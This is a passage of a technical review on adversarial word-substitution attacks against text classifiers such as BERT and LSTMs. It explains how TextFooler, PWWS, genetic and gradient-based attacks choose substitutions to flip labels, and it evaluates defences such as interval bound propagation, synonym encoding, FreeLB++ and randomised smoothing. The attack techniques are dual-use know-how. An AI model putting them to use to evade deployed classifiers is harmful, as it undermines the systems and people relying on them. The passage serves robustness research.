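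Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds, raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The attack success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, and the average rating for preserved meaning rose above 4 on both. Some of the remaining attacks expose clear errors. For example, BERT correctly labelled a sentence beginning "Skip the film" as negative, but switched to positive when the attack changed "film" to "films".

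These low success rates probably understate how often a valid attack exists. Hauser and colleagues note that such strict thresholds also exclude many substitutions that their raters accepted. With minimums of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, they found success rates of 22.5% on AG News and 42.6% on Yelp. Raising the minimums to 0.8 and 0.9 reduced the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. BERT's apparent robustness therefore depends heavily on where researchers set these thresholds.

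### Two later checks and their samples

In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) gave machine-learning graduate students 167 attacked texts and 83 originals from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. The students answered 85% of the originals correctly and 74% of the attacked texts. They suspected tampering in 29% of the attacked texts and 6% of the originals.

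All 167 attacked texts had fooled the most robust classifier in the study, a RoBERTa network that Raman and colleagues had fine-tuned with prompts and adversarial training. Attacks on weaker classifiers might have changed the texts less. Raman and colleagues report that 47% of the attacked texts were either easy to detect or had lost their original label. But the students also made mistakes on the unaltered texts, and their wrong answers and false alarms would place as many as 21% of those in the same category.

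Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark of attacks on misinformation classifiers, in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. They checked by hand the 20 attacked texts with the highest scores in each of four tasks and judged that 82.5% still worked as attacks. The score rises with automatically measured similarity to the original, so the sample consisted of the best cases. The texts also came from BERT-Attack against an LSTM, the weakest classifier in the benchmark.

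Only 29% of these texts were fully synonymous with the original. Most of the rest contained typographic or grammatical changes, small shifts in meaning, or larger changes confined to unimportant sentences of a long text. None of the 20 propaganda texts had changed too much in meaning, but five of the 20 fact-checking texts had. In one of these, the attack changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false.

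A later manual check of attacks on fact-checking classifiers had a far worse result. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that only 7% of the attacked texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa. The classifier's robustness may have forced the attack to produce worse texts, but the attack could also delete words, which may explain the result instead.

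Some researchers now use a language model to judge whether altered texts keep their meaning. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences but only 61 to 66% of the sentences altered to fool BERT, depending on the attack. This check is partly circular, because when GPT-4o gives an altered sentence a new label, the meaning may have changed or the attack may have fooled GPT-4o too.

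### The effect on comparisons between classifiers

Suppose a classifier has clean accuracy C and accuracy under attack A, and a share v of the successful attacks changed the correct label. Counting those texts as correct answers raises accuracy under attack to

A + v(C − A)

This is an upper limit, because an attacker who had to avoid invalid texts might have found valid ones instead. The correction is small for Raman and colleagues' classifier. The students' accuracy fell 11 points from 85%, which suggests a v of about 13%. That would raise the classifier's accuracy under attack from 54.0% to at most 58%.

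If v is higher for stronger classifiers, their lead under attack is larger than the published figures show. A higher v is plausible for them because TextFooler has to change more words to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM. On MR, the judges' 92% agreement suggests that v is about 8% for the LSTM. If v were 15% for BERT, a hypothetical figure, BERT's lead under attack would grow from 8.4 to 13.4 points.

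Evidence is mixed on whether extra substitutions make an attack less valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that texts with more changed words were less clear and preserved less of the original meaning, but readers were no less likely to give them the correct label. So on sentiment tasks, the extra substitutions needed to fool BERT may not raise v much. The question remains open because none of these evaluations had people rate texts produced by the same attack against a pretrained and an unpretrained classifier on the same dataset.

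Invalid attacks could also exaggerate BERT's lead. If 96% of TextFooler's successful attacks on both networks were invalid, BERT's 13.3-point lead over the LSTM on IMDB would shrink to 1.6 points. Neither network would then have many real failures for pretraining to prevent. The objection can therefore support either conclusion about pretraining, depending on how the share of invalid attacks differs between the two networks.

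### The proposed defence

Hauser and colleagues also propose a defence in two steps. During fine-tuning, they find the words in each text that matter most to the classifier and replace up to 40% of the text's words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. They favour the less similar neighbours, as attacks do, and train BERT on both the original and altered texts. To classify a new text, they make eight copies with 40% of the words, excluding stop words, replaced at random, and add up the classifier's outputs. This works because, as Jin and colleagues also found, BERT withstands random substitutions much better than those chosen by an attack.

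Training on the altered texts cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. The random copies then cut it to 3.9% and 4.4%, while lowering clean accuracy by less than one point. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first restricted both attacks to a minimum word similarity of 0.5. That restriction alone cut PWWS's success rate on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4%.

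The figures below 5% are probably too optimistic. The attacks searched for errors in the classifier without the random copies, and Hauser and colleagues applied the second step only to the resulting texts. An attacker who could query the complete system might find texts that survive both steps. Hauser and colleagues expect such an attack to remain difficult, but they did not test it.

Training on actual attacks had less consistent results. When Hauser and colleagues added training texts altered by TextFooler to the training set, the attack's success rate fell to 56.2% on AG News but rose to 95.1% on Yelp. Morris and colleagues did the same on MR, using examples from either TextFooler or their stricter version of it, and found no significant change in robustness over five training runs. This conflicts with the gain Jin and colleagues reported.

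The defence only weakly supports the idea that pretraining is enough, because it trains BERT on texts that resemble the attacks. Using the random copies without this training also lowered TextFooler's success rate, to 10.3% on AG News, but clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 87.9%. Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler tends to insert rare words. On AG News, the median replacement word appeared 18 times in the training set, and the median original word appeared 736 times. Many of these replacements should have appeared often in the billions of words used to pretrain BERT, but the attacks still worked until fine-tuning included similar substitutions.

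Ordinary BERT's resistance to attacks with stricter thresholds is better evidence that "BERT is robust". But Hauser and colleagues attacked only BERT. An LSTM might resist the same attacks almost as well, in which case the robustness would come from the limits on the attacker, not from pretraining.

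## Robust training of small classifiers without a pretrained language model

TextFooler reduced normally trained LSTMs and CNNs to almost no accuracy on film reviews. Jia and colleagues instead trained similar networks to withstand every allowed combination of substitutions. Their best CNN, whose only pretrained part was a set of GloVe word vectors, kept 75.0% accuracy on IMDB under an attack that reduced a normally trained CNN to 7.9%.

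### The genetic attack and PWWS

Jia and colleagues tested their networks with a genetic attack adapted from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues' *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). The attack maintains a population of altered texts. To mutate a text, it picks a word at random and replaces it with the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, skipping any that a language model rates as implausible. To combine two texts, it takes the word at each position from one or the other at random. It repeats these steps until the classifier mislabels a text or the attack reaches its limit on rounds. Jia and colleagues used populations of 60 and a limit of 40 rounds.

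The original attack could replace the same word several times, so a text could gradually lose its meaning. Jia and colleagues prevented this by fixing each word's allowed substitutes based on the original text.

PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", is a greedy attack from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word wi, it finds the WordNet synonym that causes the largest fall in the correct label's probability, ΔPi. It also measures the word's saliency Si, which is the fall in that probability when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place. It then makes the replacements in descending order of

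softmax(S)i · ΔPi

until the label changes. (The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to one.) On IMDB, PWWS cut a CNN's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% and a bidirectional LSTM's from 84.9% to 2.0%, while replacing less than 4% of the words.

PWWS also swaps names and numbers for others of the same type that are common in texts with a different label. These replacements are not synonyms. The attack succeeded on one negative review by changing only the rating, from "1/10" to "7".

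### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates an upper bound on the loss for any variant of a text, instead of searching for the worst variant.

The calculation starts with a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes, which runs from the smallest value to the largest in each coordinate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and its substitutes "great" and "fine" have (1.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). The box runs from 0.8 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.7 in the second.

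Now take a layer that computes z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2. Both weights are positive, so z is largest when both coordinates are at the top of their ranges, which gives 2(1.4) + 0.7 − 2 = 1.5. It is smallest at the bottom of both ranges, which gives 2(0.8) + 0.2 − 2 = −0.2. For any weights a, bias b and box from l to u, the output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = ½ a·(l + u) + b and r = ½ |a|·(u − l)

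Many networks follow such a layer with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU changes the interval from −0.2 to 1.5 into one from 0 to 1.5. Suppose the classifier's final score is 2h − 0.4, where h is the output of the ReLU and a positive score means a positive review. IBP then places the score between −0.4 and 2.6. Because the lower end is negative, IBP cannot certify that the review stays classified as positive.

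But the actual scores for "good", "great" and "fine" are 0.6, 1.6 and 0.2, so the classifier is right in all three cases. The bound is loose because the box includes points, such as (0.8, 0.2), that don't correspond to any word, and further layers can make it looser.

Researchers had already used IBP on image classifiers. Jia and colleagues added rules for the operations that LSTMs and attention layers need. For example, when a network multiplies two numbers that each lie in a known interval, the smallest and largest possible products each occur at one of the four combinations of the intervals' endpoints.

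They then trained each network to minimise

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U

where L is the ordinary loss on the original text, U is IBP's upper bound on the loss over all allowed variants, and κ sets the balance between them. In the min-max problem of adversarial training, a search for attacks can underestimate the inner maximum, while U can only overestimate it. A low enough U therefore proves that no allowed variant fools the classifier.

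This training is delicate. Jia and colleagues started with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them to full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start, the LSTM's certified accuracy on held-out reviews fell from 62.5% to 43.7%. They also added a trainable layer that rearranges the GloVe vectors so that substitutes fit into smaller boxes. Without it, they could not get a CNN above 52.2% certified accuracy, barely better than guessing.

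### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues compared certified training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. Their bag-of-words model averages or sums the word vectors, ignoring word order. The attention model for SNLI compares each word of one sentence with the words of the other. The first three columns of figures give percentage accuracy under the genetic attack, and the last gives the share of test texts proved robust.

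| Dataset | Network | Normal training | Data augmentation | Certified training | Certified accuracy after certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 9.6 | 34.6 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB | CNN | 7.9 | 35.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 40.5 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI | Attention | 40.3 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

The training method matters far more than the architecture. Certified training raised accuracy under attack by 58 to 67 points on IMDB, while the best and worst networks trained this way differ by about 10 points. Even a bag-of-words model did better than the LSTM. Jia and colleagues suspect that IBP's bounds are looser for LSTMs because errors accumulate as the network processes a long text.

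For the networks with certified training, the accuracy certified by IBP is close to the accuracy measured under attack. The CNN's true robust accuracy on IMDB is between the certified 74.2% and the measured 75.0%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured figure by less than a point. With data augmentation instead, the CNN kept 35.2% accuracy under attack, but IBP could certify only 0.3% of its answers, so a stronger attack might lower that figure much further.

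With certified training, the genetic attack either fooled the CNN by changing a couple of words or failed altogether. Before the attack, the certified CNN had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of the reviews where the attack succeeded, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN.

### Why random and stored examples teach too little

Data augmentation covers only a tiny part of the search space. A typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ variants, and Jia and colleagues tried at most 64 random ones per review. If each word has eight substitutes, a random variant contains a given combination of three swaps about once in 729 tries, and a given combination of ten about once in 3.5 billion. Training on random variants can therefore teach a classifier to resist some small changes but leave it vulnerable to an attacker who combines many swaps, as Jia and colleagues found.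 SNLI hypotheses have far fewer variants, which probably explains why augmentation came within 3 to 7 points of certified training there.

Adding attacked texts to the training set works better than adding randomly changed texts only if there are enough attacked texts. Alzantot and colleagues tried adversarial training and found no improvement. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) used PWWS to generate attacked texts equal to 10% of the training set and retrained on the enlarged set. On IMDB, this raised a CNN's accuracy under PWWS attack only from 4.4% to 5.3%.

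Because stored examples target the old network, the obvious remedy is to generate new attacks throughout training, which requires a much faster attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution*, avoid testing each synonym separately. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every word vector and estimate the effect of replacing w with w′ as

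(w′ − w) · ∇w L

The attack estimates the effect of each replacement by multiplying the length of the gradient by the distance that the replacement moves the word in the gradient's direction. It makes the replacement with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Against an LSTM on AG News, it processed 200 texts in 29 seconds, while the next fastest attack in the comparison took 643 seconds.

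During training, Wang, Yang and colleagues attack the current version of the network and train it on both the original and attacked texts. They also add a penalty when the network's outputs for a text and its attacked version differ, a technique called logit pairing. The table gives accuracy under the PWWS attack on AG News, with the stored examples from Wang, Jin and colleagues for comparison.

| Network | Normal training | Stored PWWS examples | New attacks during training | New attacks with logit pairing |
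|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 37.5 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| LSTM | 30.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 29.0 | 53.5 | 86.5 | 87.5 |

Training on new attacks gave accuracy under attack 25 to 33 points higher than training on stored ones. Some of this gain may come from the number of new attacks, since stored attacks made up only a small part of the training data. The full method lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Each accuracy under attack was measured on only 200 texts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

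Wang, Yang and colleagues, who did not test BERT, found that IBP worked poorly for training LSTMs on larger datasets. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, an LSTM's clean accuracy was 75.1% with normal training and 51.2% with IBP.

### What the guarantee costs

Certified training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and the bag-of-words model's on SNLI from 83% to 79%. Jia and colleagues found that the CNN underfit, labelling only 86% of its training reviews correctly. Making it deeper or wider did not help, so a lack of capacity was probably not the cause.

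Loose bounds and poor synonyms may each be part of the explanation. Jia and colleagues print an attacked review in which "worst" becomes "toughest". A classifier that must treat these words alike loses one of the clearest signs of a bad review.

The guarantee also applies only to substitution sets that the defender knew during training. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 have no substitutes, so a classifier can become robust partly by relying on words that this attacker cannot change. Jia and colleagues noticed a version of this problem and deleted all words outside the vocabulary, since the attacker could never replace them. An attacker with a broader list of substitutes could still replace some of the words that remain.

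IBP is also hard to apply to deep transformers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers doubled the width of the intervals, the final intervals would be 4,096 times as wide as the initial ones. According to Ye and colleagues, IBP also needs one vector per word, while BERT splits many words into pieces.

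Ye and colleagues avoid both problems with randomised smoothing. Their method makes many copies of a text with random word substitutions, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. An attacker's substitutions can shift the distribution of these copies only by a limited amount, so they cannot overturn a large enough majority for one label. With the same substitution sets, the method certified 81.2% of IMDB reviews for a CNN and 87.4% for BERT, compared with 79.7% for a CNN trained with IBP.

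These proofs also depend on the list of substitutes. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list only 9.5% accuracy for the same defence on BERT under TextFooler. TextFooler allows substitutes that are less similar to the original word than those the proofs cover, but the two experiments may also differ in other ways.

### Giving synonyms the same code

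Wang, Jin and colleagues change the classifier's input rather than its training procedure. Their synonym encoding method replaces every word with a code shared by its synonyms, so swapping one synonym for another leaves the encoded input unchanged.

Jia and colleagues found that merging all neighbours puts "good" and "bad" in the same class, because a chain of neighbours connects them. Synonym encoding limits such chains by assigning codes to words in order, from the most to the least frequent. A word without a code takes the code of its nearest synonym that already has one, or becomes its own code if none does. Any of its synonyms that still lack a code then get the same one. Existing codes never merge, so two groups can stay separate even if a word in one is a synonym of a word in the other. Some true synonyms therefore end up with different codes, and an attacker can still change the classifier's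 input by swapping them.

The next table gives accuracy on IMDB before and after the genetic attack.

| Network | Normal training | Stored PWWS examples | IBP | Synonym encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.7 → 7.1 | 89.1 → 10.7 | 78.6 → 71.5 | 86.8 → 71.8 |
| LSTM | 87.3 → 2.6 | 89.6 → 9.0 | 79.5 → 69.0 | 86.8 → 77.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 88.2 → 1.8 | 90.3 → 7.2 | 78.2 → 72.5 | 87.6 → 71.6 |
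| BERT | 92.3 → 40.7 | 92.5 → 57.4 | not tested | 89.5 → 89.3 |

Synonym encoding matches or beats IBP under attack and loses much less clean accuracy. With the encoding, an LSTM with no pretrained layers was far more accurate under attack than a normally fine-tuned BERT, though BERT with the encoding was more accurate still.

BERT's resistance was near-perfect largely because Wang, Jin and colleagues built the attacker's synonyms and the codes from the same word vectors, so the encoding erased most of the attacker's changes before they reached the network. They also attacked only 200 texts per network, all of which the network had classified correctly before the attack. When Bouri and Saoud repeated the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews, the CNN with synonym encoding had 63.5% accuracy and the bidirectional LSTM had 63.7%, each about 8 points lower than Wang, Jin and colleagues had reported.

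### Growth Bound Matrices

Bouri and Saoud try to make a network less sensitive to its input in general, without generating attacks or computing a box for each text. Let F be the part of the network that processes the word vectors. Its Growth Bound Matrix M contains, for every output i and input j, an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input:

|∂Fi/∂xj| ≤ Mij for every x

If an attacker shifts the input by δ, output i can then change by at most Σj Mij |δj|. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and all the entries of M. The table compares this defence with the others on IMDB, using Bouri and Saoud's own figures. The PSO attack searches with a swarm of candidate texts and takes its substitutes from HowNet.

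| Network and attack | Normal training | IBP | Fast gradient projection with logit pairing | Synonym encoding | Growth Bound Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, no attack | 89.7 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
| CNN, PWWS | 0.6 | 75.9 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 76.3 |
| CNN, genetic attack | 2.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 76.6 |
| CNN, PSO | 1.4 | 75.9 | 64.7 | 61.5 | 84.3 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, no attack | 89.1 | 77.6 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
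| Bidirectional LSTM, PWWS | 0.2 | 67.5 | 72.2 | 61.9 | 76.8 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, genetic attack | 1.6 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 77.8 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, PSO | 0.3 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 62.2 | 84.3 |

On the CNN, the new method is as accurate as IBP under PWWS and the genetic attack, and its clean accuracy is 8.5 points higher. A defence that trains on the convex hull of each word's synonyms, the whole region between their vectors, came within about two points of the new method under the genetic attack on both networks. The new method also trains much faster than IBP, taking 25 seconds per pass through the data for the bidirectional LSTM instead of almost five minutes.

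Bouri and Saoud describe the 84.3% as certified accuracy, 16.7 points above IBP. Both numbers match the results for the bidirectional LSTM under PSO, so they come from testing against one attack and don't guarantee robustness to other variants. The matrix, as they use it, is also a weak basis for a proof. For the LSTM, they compute it only for the last step in each direction, although most substitutions occur earlier in the text. For the CNN, its entries are the largest filter weights connecting an input to an output. Training could shrink those weights and enlarge the ones in the final layer, which the matrix leaves out, without making the network more robust.

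In its most striking result, the method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews from 10.3% to 90.6%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 92.1%. With the same method, S4, a newer type of sequence model trained without a pretrained encoder, reached only 52.6% under TextFooler.

BERT's result is hard to explain by the reasoning behind the method. Bouri and Saoud froze BERT and trained only a small network on top of it, so the penalty could not make BERT's output less sensitive to substitutions. The small network may have learned to ignore changes in that output. Alternatively, its probabilities may have become so flat that TextFooler, which relies on small drops in them, could no longer identify effective substitutions. A label-only attack could help distinguish these explanations, but Bouri and Saoud ran only attacks that use the probabilities.

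## Eleven defences compared on one BERT classifier

The defences described so far are hard to rank because each team chose its own classifiers and attacks. In 2021, Li and colleagues removed much of this variation by fine-tuning BERT with each of eleven defences and attacking the resulting classifiers under the same rules. The best defence raised accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5%.

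### The rules and the defences

The attackers had to keep a similarity score of at least 0.84 and could use up to 50 substitutes and 50 queries per word. They could change at most 30% of the words in a news item (about 13 in an average item) or 10% in an IMDB review (about 21 in an average review). Li and colleagues chose the limits on substitutes and changed words by raising them until further increases barely helped five common attacks.

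The query cap hardly affects a greedy attack such as TextFooler, which tries each word's substitutes only once. Genetic and swarm searches need far more queries and did poorly under the cap in preliminary tests, so the benchmark measures resistance to greedy attacks only.

The eleven defences work in four ways:

- Adversarial data augmentation adds attacked texts to the training set. MixADA also trains on blends of examples.
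- PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT and FreeLB++ use embedding-space adversarial training, which shifts word vectors to raise the loss.
- DNE and ASCC also train on altered word vectors, but keep each one within the region spanned by the word's synonyms.
- SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the answers.

Some of these defences need a list of synonyms. Li and colleagues built the defenders' lists from ordinary GloVe vectors and the attackers' from counter-fitted ones, but the lists still overlap a good deal. About 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also appear in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' lists include 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

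### Training on shifted word vectors

Let X be the word vectors of a text and δ a shift added to them. Embedding-space adversarial training looks for a harmful δ in several steps:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ )

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift δ. Dividing gₜ by its length ‖gₜ‖ gives every step the same length, α. The projection Π then shrinks the total shift δ to length ε if it is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

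PGD-K takes K such steps and trains the network on the final shift. FreeLB, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, makes use of the earlier steps too. The computation that produces gₜ also yields the gradient for the network's parameters θ at almost no extra cost. FreeLB averages these gradients over all K steps and then updates the network once, with learning rate τ:

θ ← θ − τ · (1/K) · Σ ∇θ L(θ; X + δₜ, y), summed over t = 0, …, K − 1

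Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary texts rather than resistance to attacks. It raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They kept the shifts in word vectors small to preserve the text's meaning. But replacing one word with another moves the vector much further than such limits usually allow, as Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *SemRoDe*.

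Li and colleagues removed the projection from FreeLB and named the result FreeLB++. The shift still cannot grow without bound, because each step adds a vector of length α:

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ‖δₜ₋₁‖ + α ≤ ‖δₜ₋₂‖ + 2α ≤ … ≤ ‖δ₀‖ + tα

If the search starts from zero, the total shift is at most the number of steps times the step size, so taking more steps widens the search. If ε is tight, though, the extra steps soon bring the shift to that limit.

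*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports a default step size of 0.03 in its software. At that size, 30 steps can cover a distance of at most 0.9, which is 90 times a typical ε of 0.01. That distance is still below 1, which would explain why a limit of 1 gave the same results as no limit in the experiment below, which measured accuracy under attack on AG News.

| Limit ε | PGD-K, TextFooler | PGD-K, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
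|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1, or no limit | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The wider search more than doubled PGD-K's accuracy under TextFooler and raised FreeLB's by 15 points, but it did not help FreeLB against BERT-Attack.

Without the limit, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD-K, then fell with more steps. Li and colleagues suspect that the shifted vectors then no longer resemble the original text. Formento and colleagues give an example from a news item about Tiger Woods, in which the phrase "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors" when each shifted vector was read as its nearest word after about 30 steps.

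### Classifying random copies

SAFER, the method from Ye and colleagues, randomly replaces each word with one from its "perturbation set" of up to 100 related words. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the synonym's perturbation set contains mostly the same words, so the random copies change little.

To turn this into a proof, let qₓ be the smallest share of word x's perturbation set that also belongs to the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change R words, the share of copies receiving a given label can change by at most

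q = 1 − (the product of the R smallest values of qₓ in the text)

An attack could lower the correct label's share by q and raise another label's by q, so the answer is safe if the correct label leads by more than 2q. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker may change ten words and each has an overlap of 0.99. Then q is about 0.096, and the correct label needs a lead of more than 19 percentage points, so a split of 60% to 40% is enough.

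Larger perturbation sets overlap more, but substituting words from them obscures the text's meaning more. With a CNN on IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 65.6% of reviews using sets of up to 20 words and 81.2% using sets of up to 100. With sets of up to 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell from about 88% to 67.5%, and certified accuracy fell to 65.1%.

RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them, so it needs no list of synonyms. On AG News it hides 90% of the words in each copy of the input, which probably explains why its clean accuracy is the lowest in the comparison.

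### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent, with 1,000 attacked texts per dataset.

| Defence | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
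| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
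| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy under TextFooler on both datasets, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher than plain BERT's. It also has the highest accuracy under a third attack, TextBugger, with 55.9% on AG News and 42.9% on IMDB.

The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where RanMASK scored 49.5% and FreeLB++ 41.8%. That 7.7-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 1,000 texts. Five other defences also scored higher than FreeLB++, but by at most 3.2 points, and some of those differences could be due to chance.

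Data augmentation did far better on news items than on reviews. It added only 1.6 points under BERT-Attack on IMDB, even though, unlike most of the other defences, it requires knowing the attack in advance. Long reviews have so many variants that stored examples cover very few of them, a problem Jia and colleagues had already found with smaller networks.

The comparison somewhat favours FreeLB++, because it was the only vector-shifting defence given the wider search. PGD-K scored 24.8% under TextFooler with its usual limit but 45.2% without one, so most of FreeLB++'s lead over PGD-K comes from the size of the shifts.

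All eleven classifiers started from the same pretrained network, so the differences between them come from the defences. FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks by 32.4 points on AG News. In Jin and colleagues' tests, normally trained BERT scored 8.7 points higher than an LSTM on the same dataset.

### Defences that know the attacker's synonyms

Li and colleagues repeated the AG News test after giving three defences the attacker's substitution sets. Under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, DNE's from 28.7% to 44.9% and ASCC's from 28.2% to 39.0%. Testing a defence only when it has the attacker's substitution sets can therefore make it look 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate than it would be against an attacker using different sets.

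SAFER, the method from Ye and colleagues, likewise proves robustness only to substitutions from a known list of close synonyms. This is why it could certify 87.4% of IMDB reviews for BERT but kept only 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler in the benchmark.

### Defences that hide the scores

SAFER and RanMASK can combine their copies either by averaging the scores that the classifier gives each label or by counting each copy as one vote. On AG News, Li and colleagues found that this choice has a large effect on accuracy under TextFooler.

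| Defence | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of words | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of words | 37.9 | 47.9 |

TextFooler relies on small changes in the correct label's probability to guide its search. When the copies differ only slightly, nearly all of them vote for the same label, and swapping one word often changes no votes. The attack then has no signal to follow and abandons that word.

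When RanMASK hid 5% of words and averaged the scores, it was barely more robust than plain BERT. Switching from averaging to voting added 47 points without further training, so most of that gain probably comes from hiding the scores from the attacker. Li and colleagues therefore used averaged scores in the main comparison. An attack that needs only the predicted label, such as the one by Maheshwary and colleagues, would be a fairer test of voting.

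A single classifier can hide its scores too, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. A classifier turns its raw scores l into probabilities with the formula

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

where the temperature T is normally 1. Suppose the correct one of two labels leads by 3 points, and a word swap reduces the lead to 2. At T = 1, the correct label's probability falls from 95% to 88%, which tells the attacker that the swap helped. At T = 0.1, both probabilities are above 99.999999%, and a computer may round them to exactly 1.

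Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of DeBERTa, a later encoder, on film-review sentences. This cannot change which label has the highest score, so clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Some adversarial training methods had the same effect by accident, because a step that normalises gradients made the classifier overconfident. When the attacker rescaled the scores, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

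The benchmark predates this check, so hidden scores might account for part of FreeLB++'s gain as well.

The same doubt applies to the best result from Wang and Lin, who tested BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Training at a temperature of about 10, which Raina and colleagues had proposed as a way to gain real robustness, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3%. A network that learns with its scores divided by 10 tends to produce larger scores, so its probabilities become extreme when the division is removed. Wang and Lin ran the attacks with default settings and do not mention any rescaling.

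### Later tests of the ranking

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, returned to training on real word swaps. Their method, A2T, ranks all the words of a text with a single gradient computation instead of deleting them one by one, and checks similarity with a smaller network. Together these changes cut the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 seconds to 5,988.

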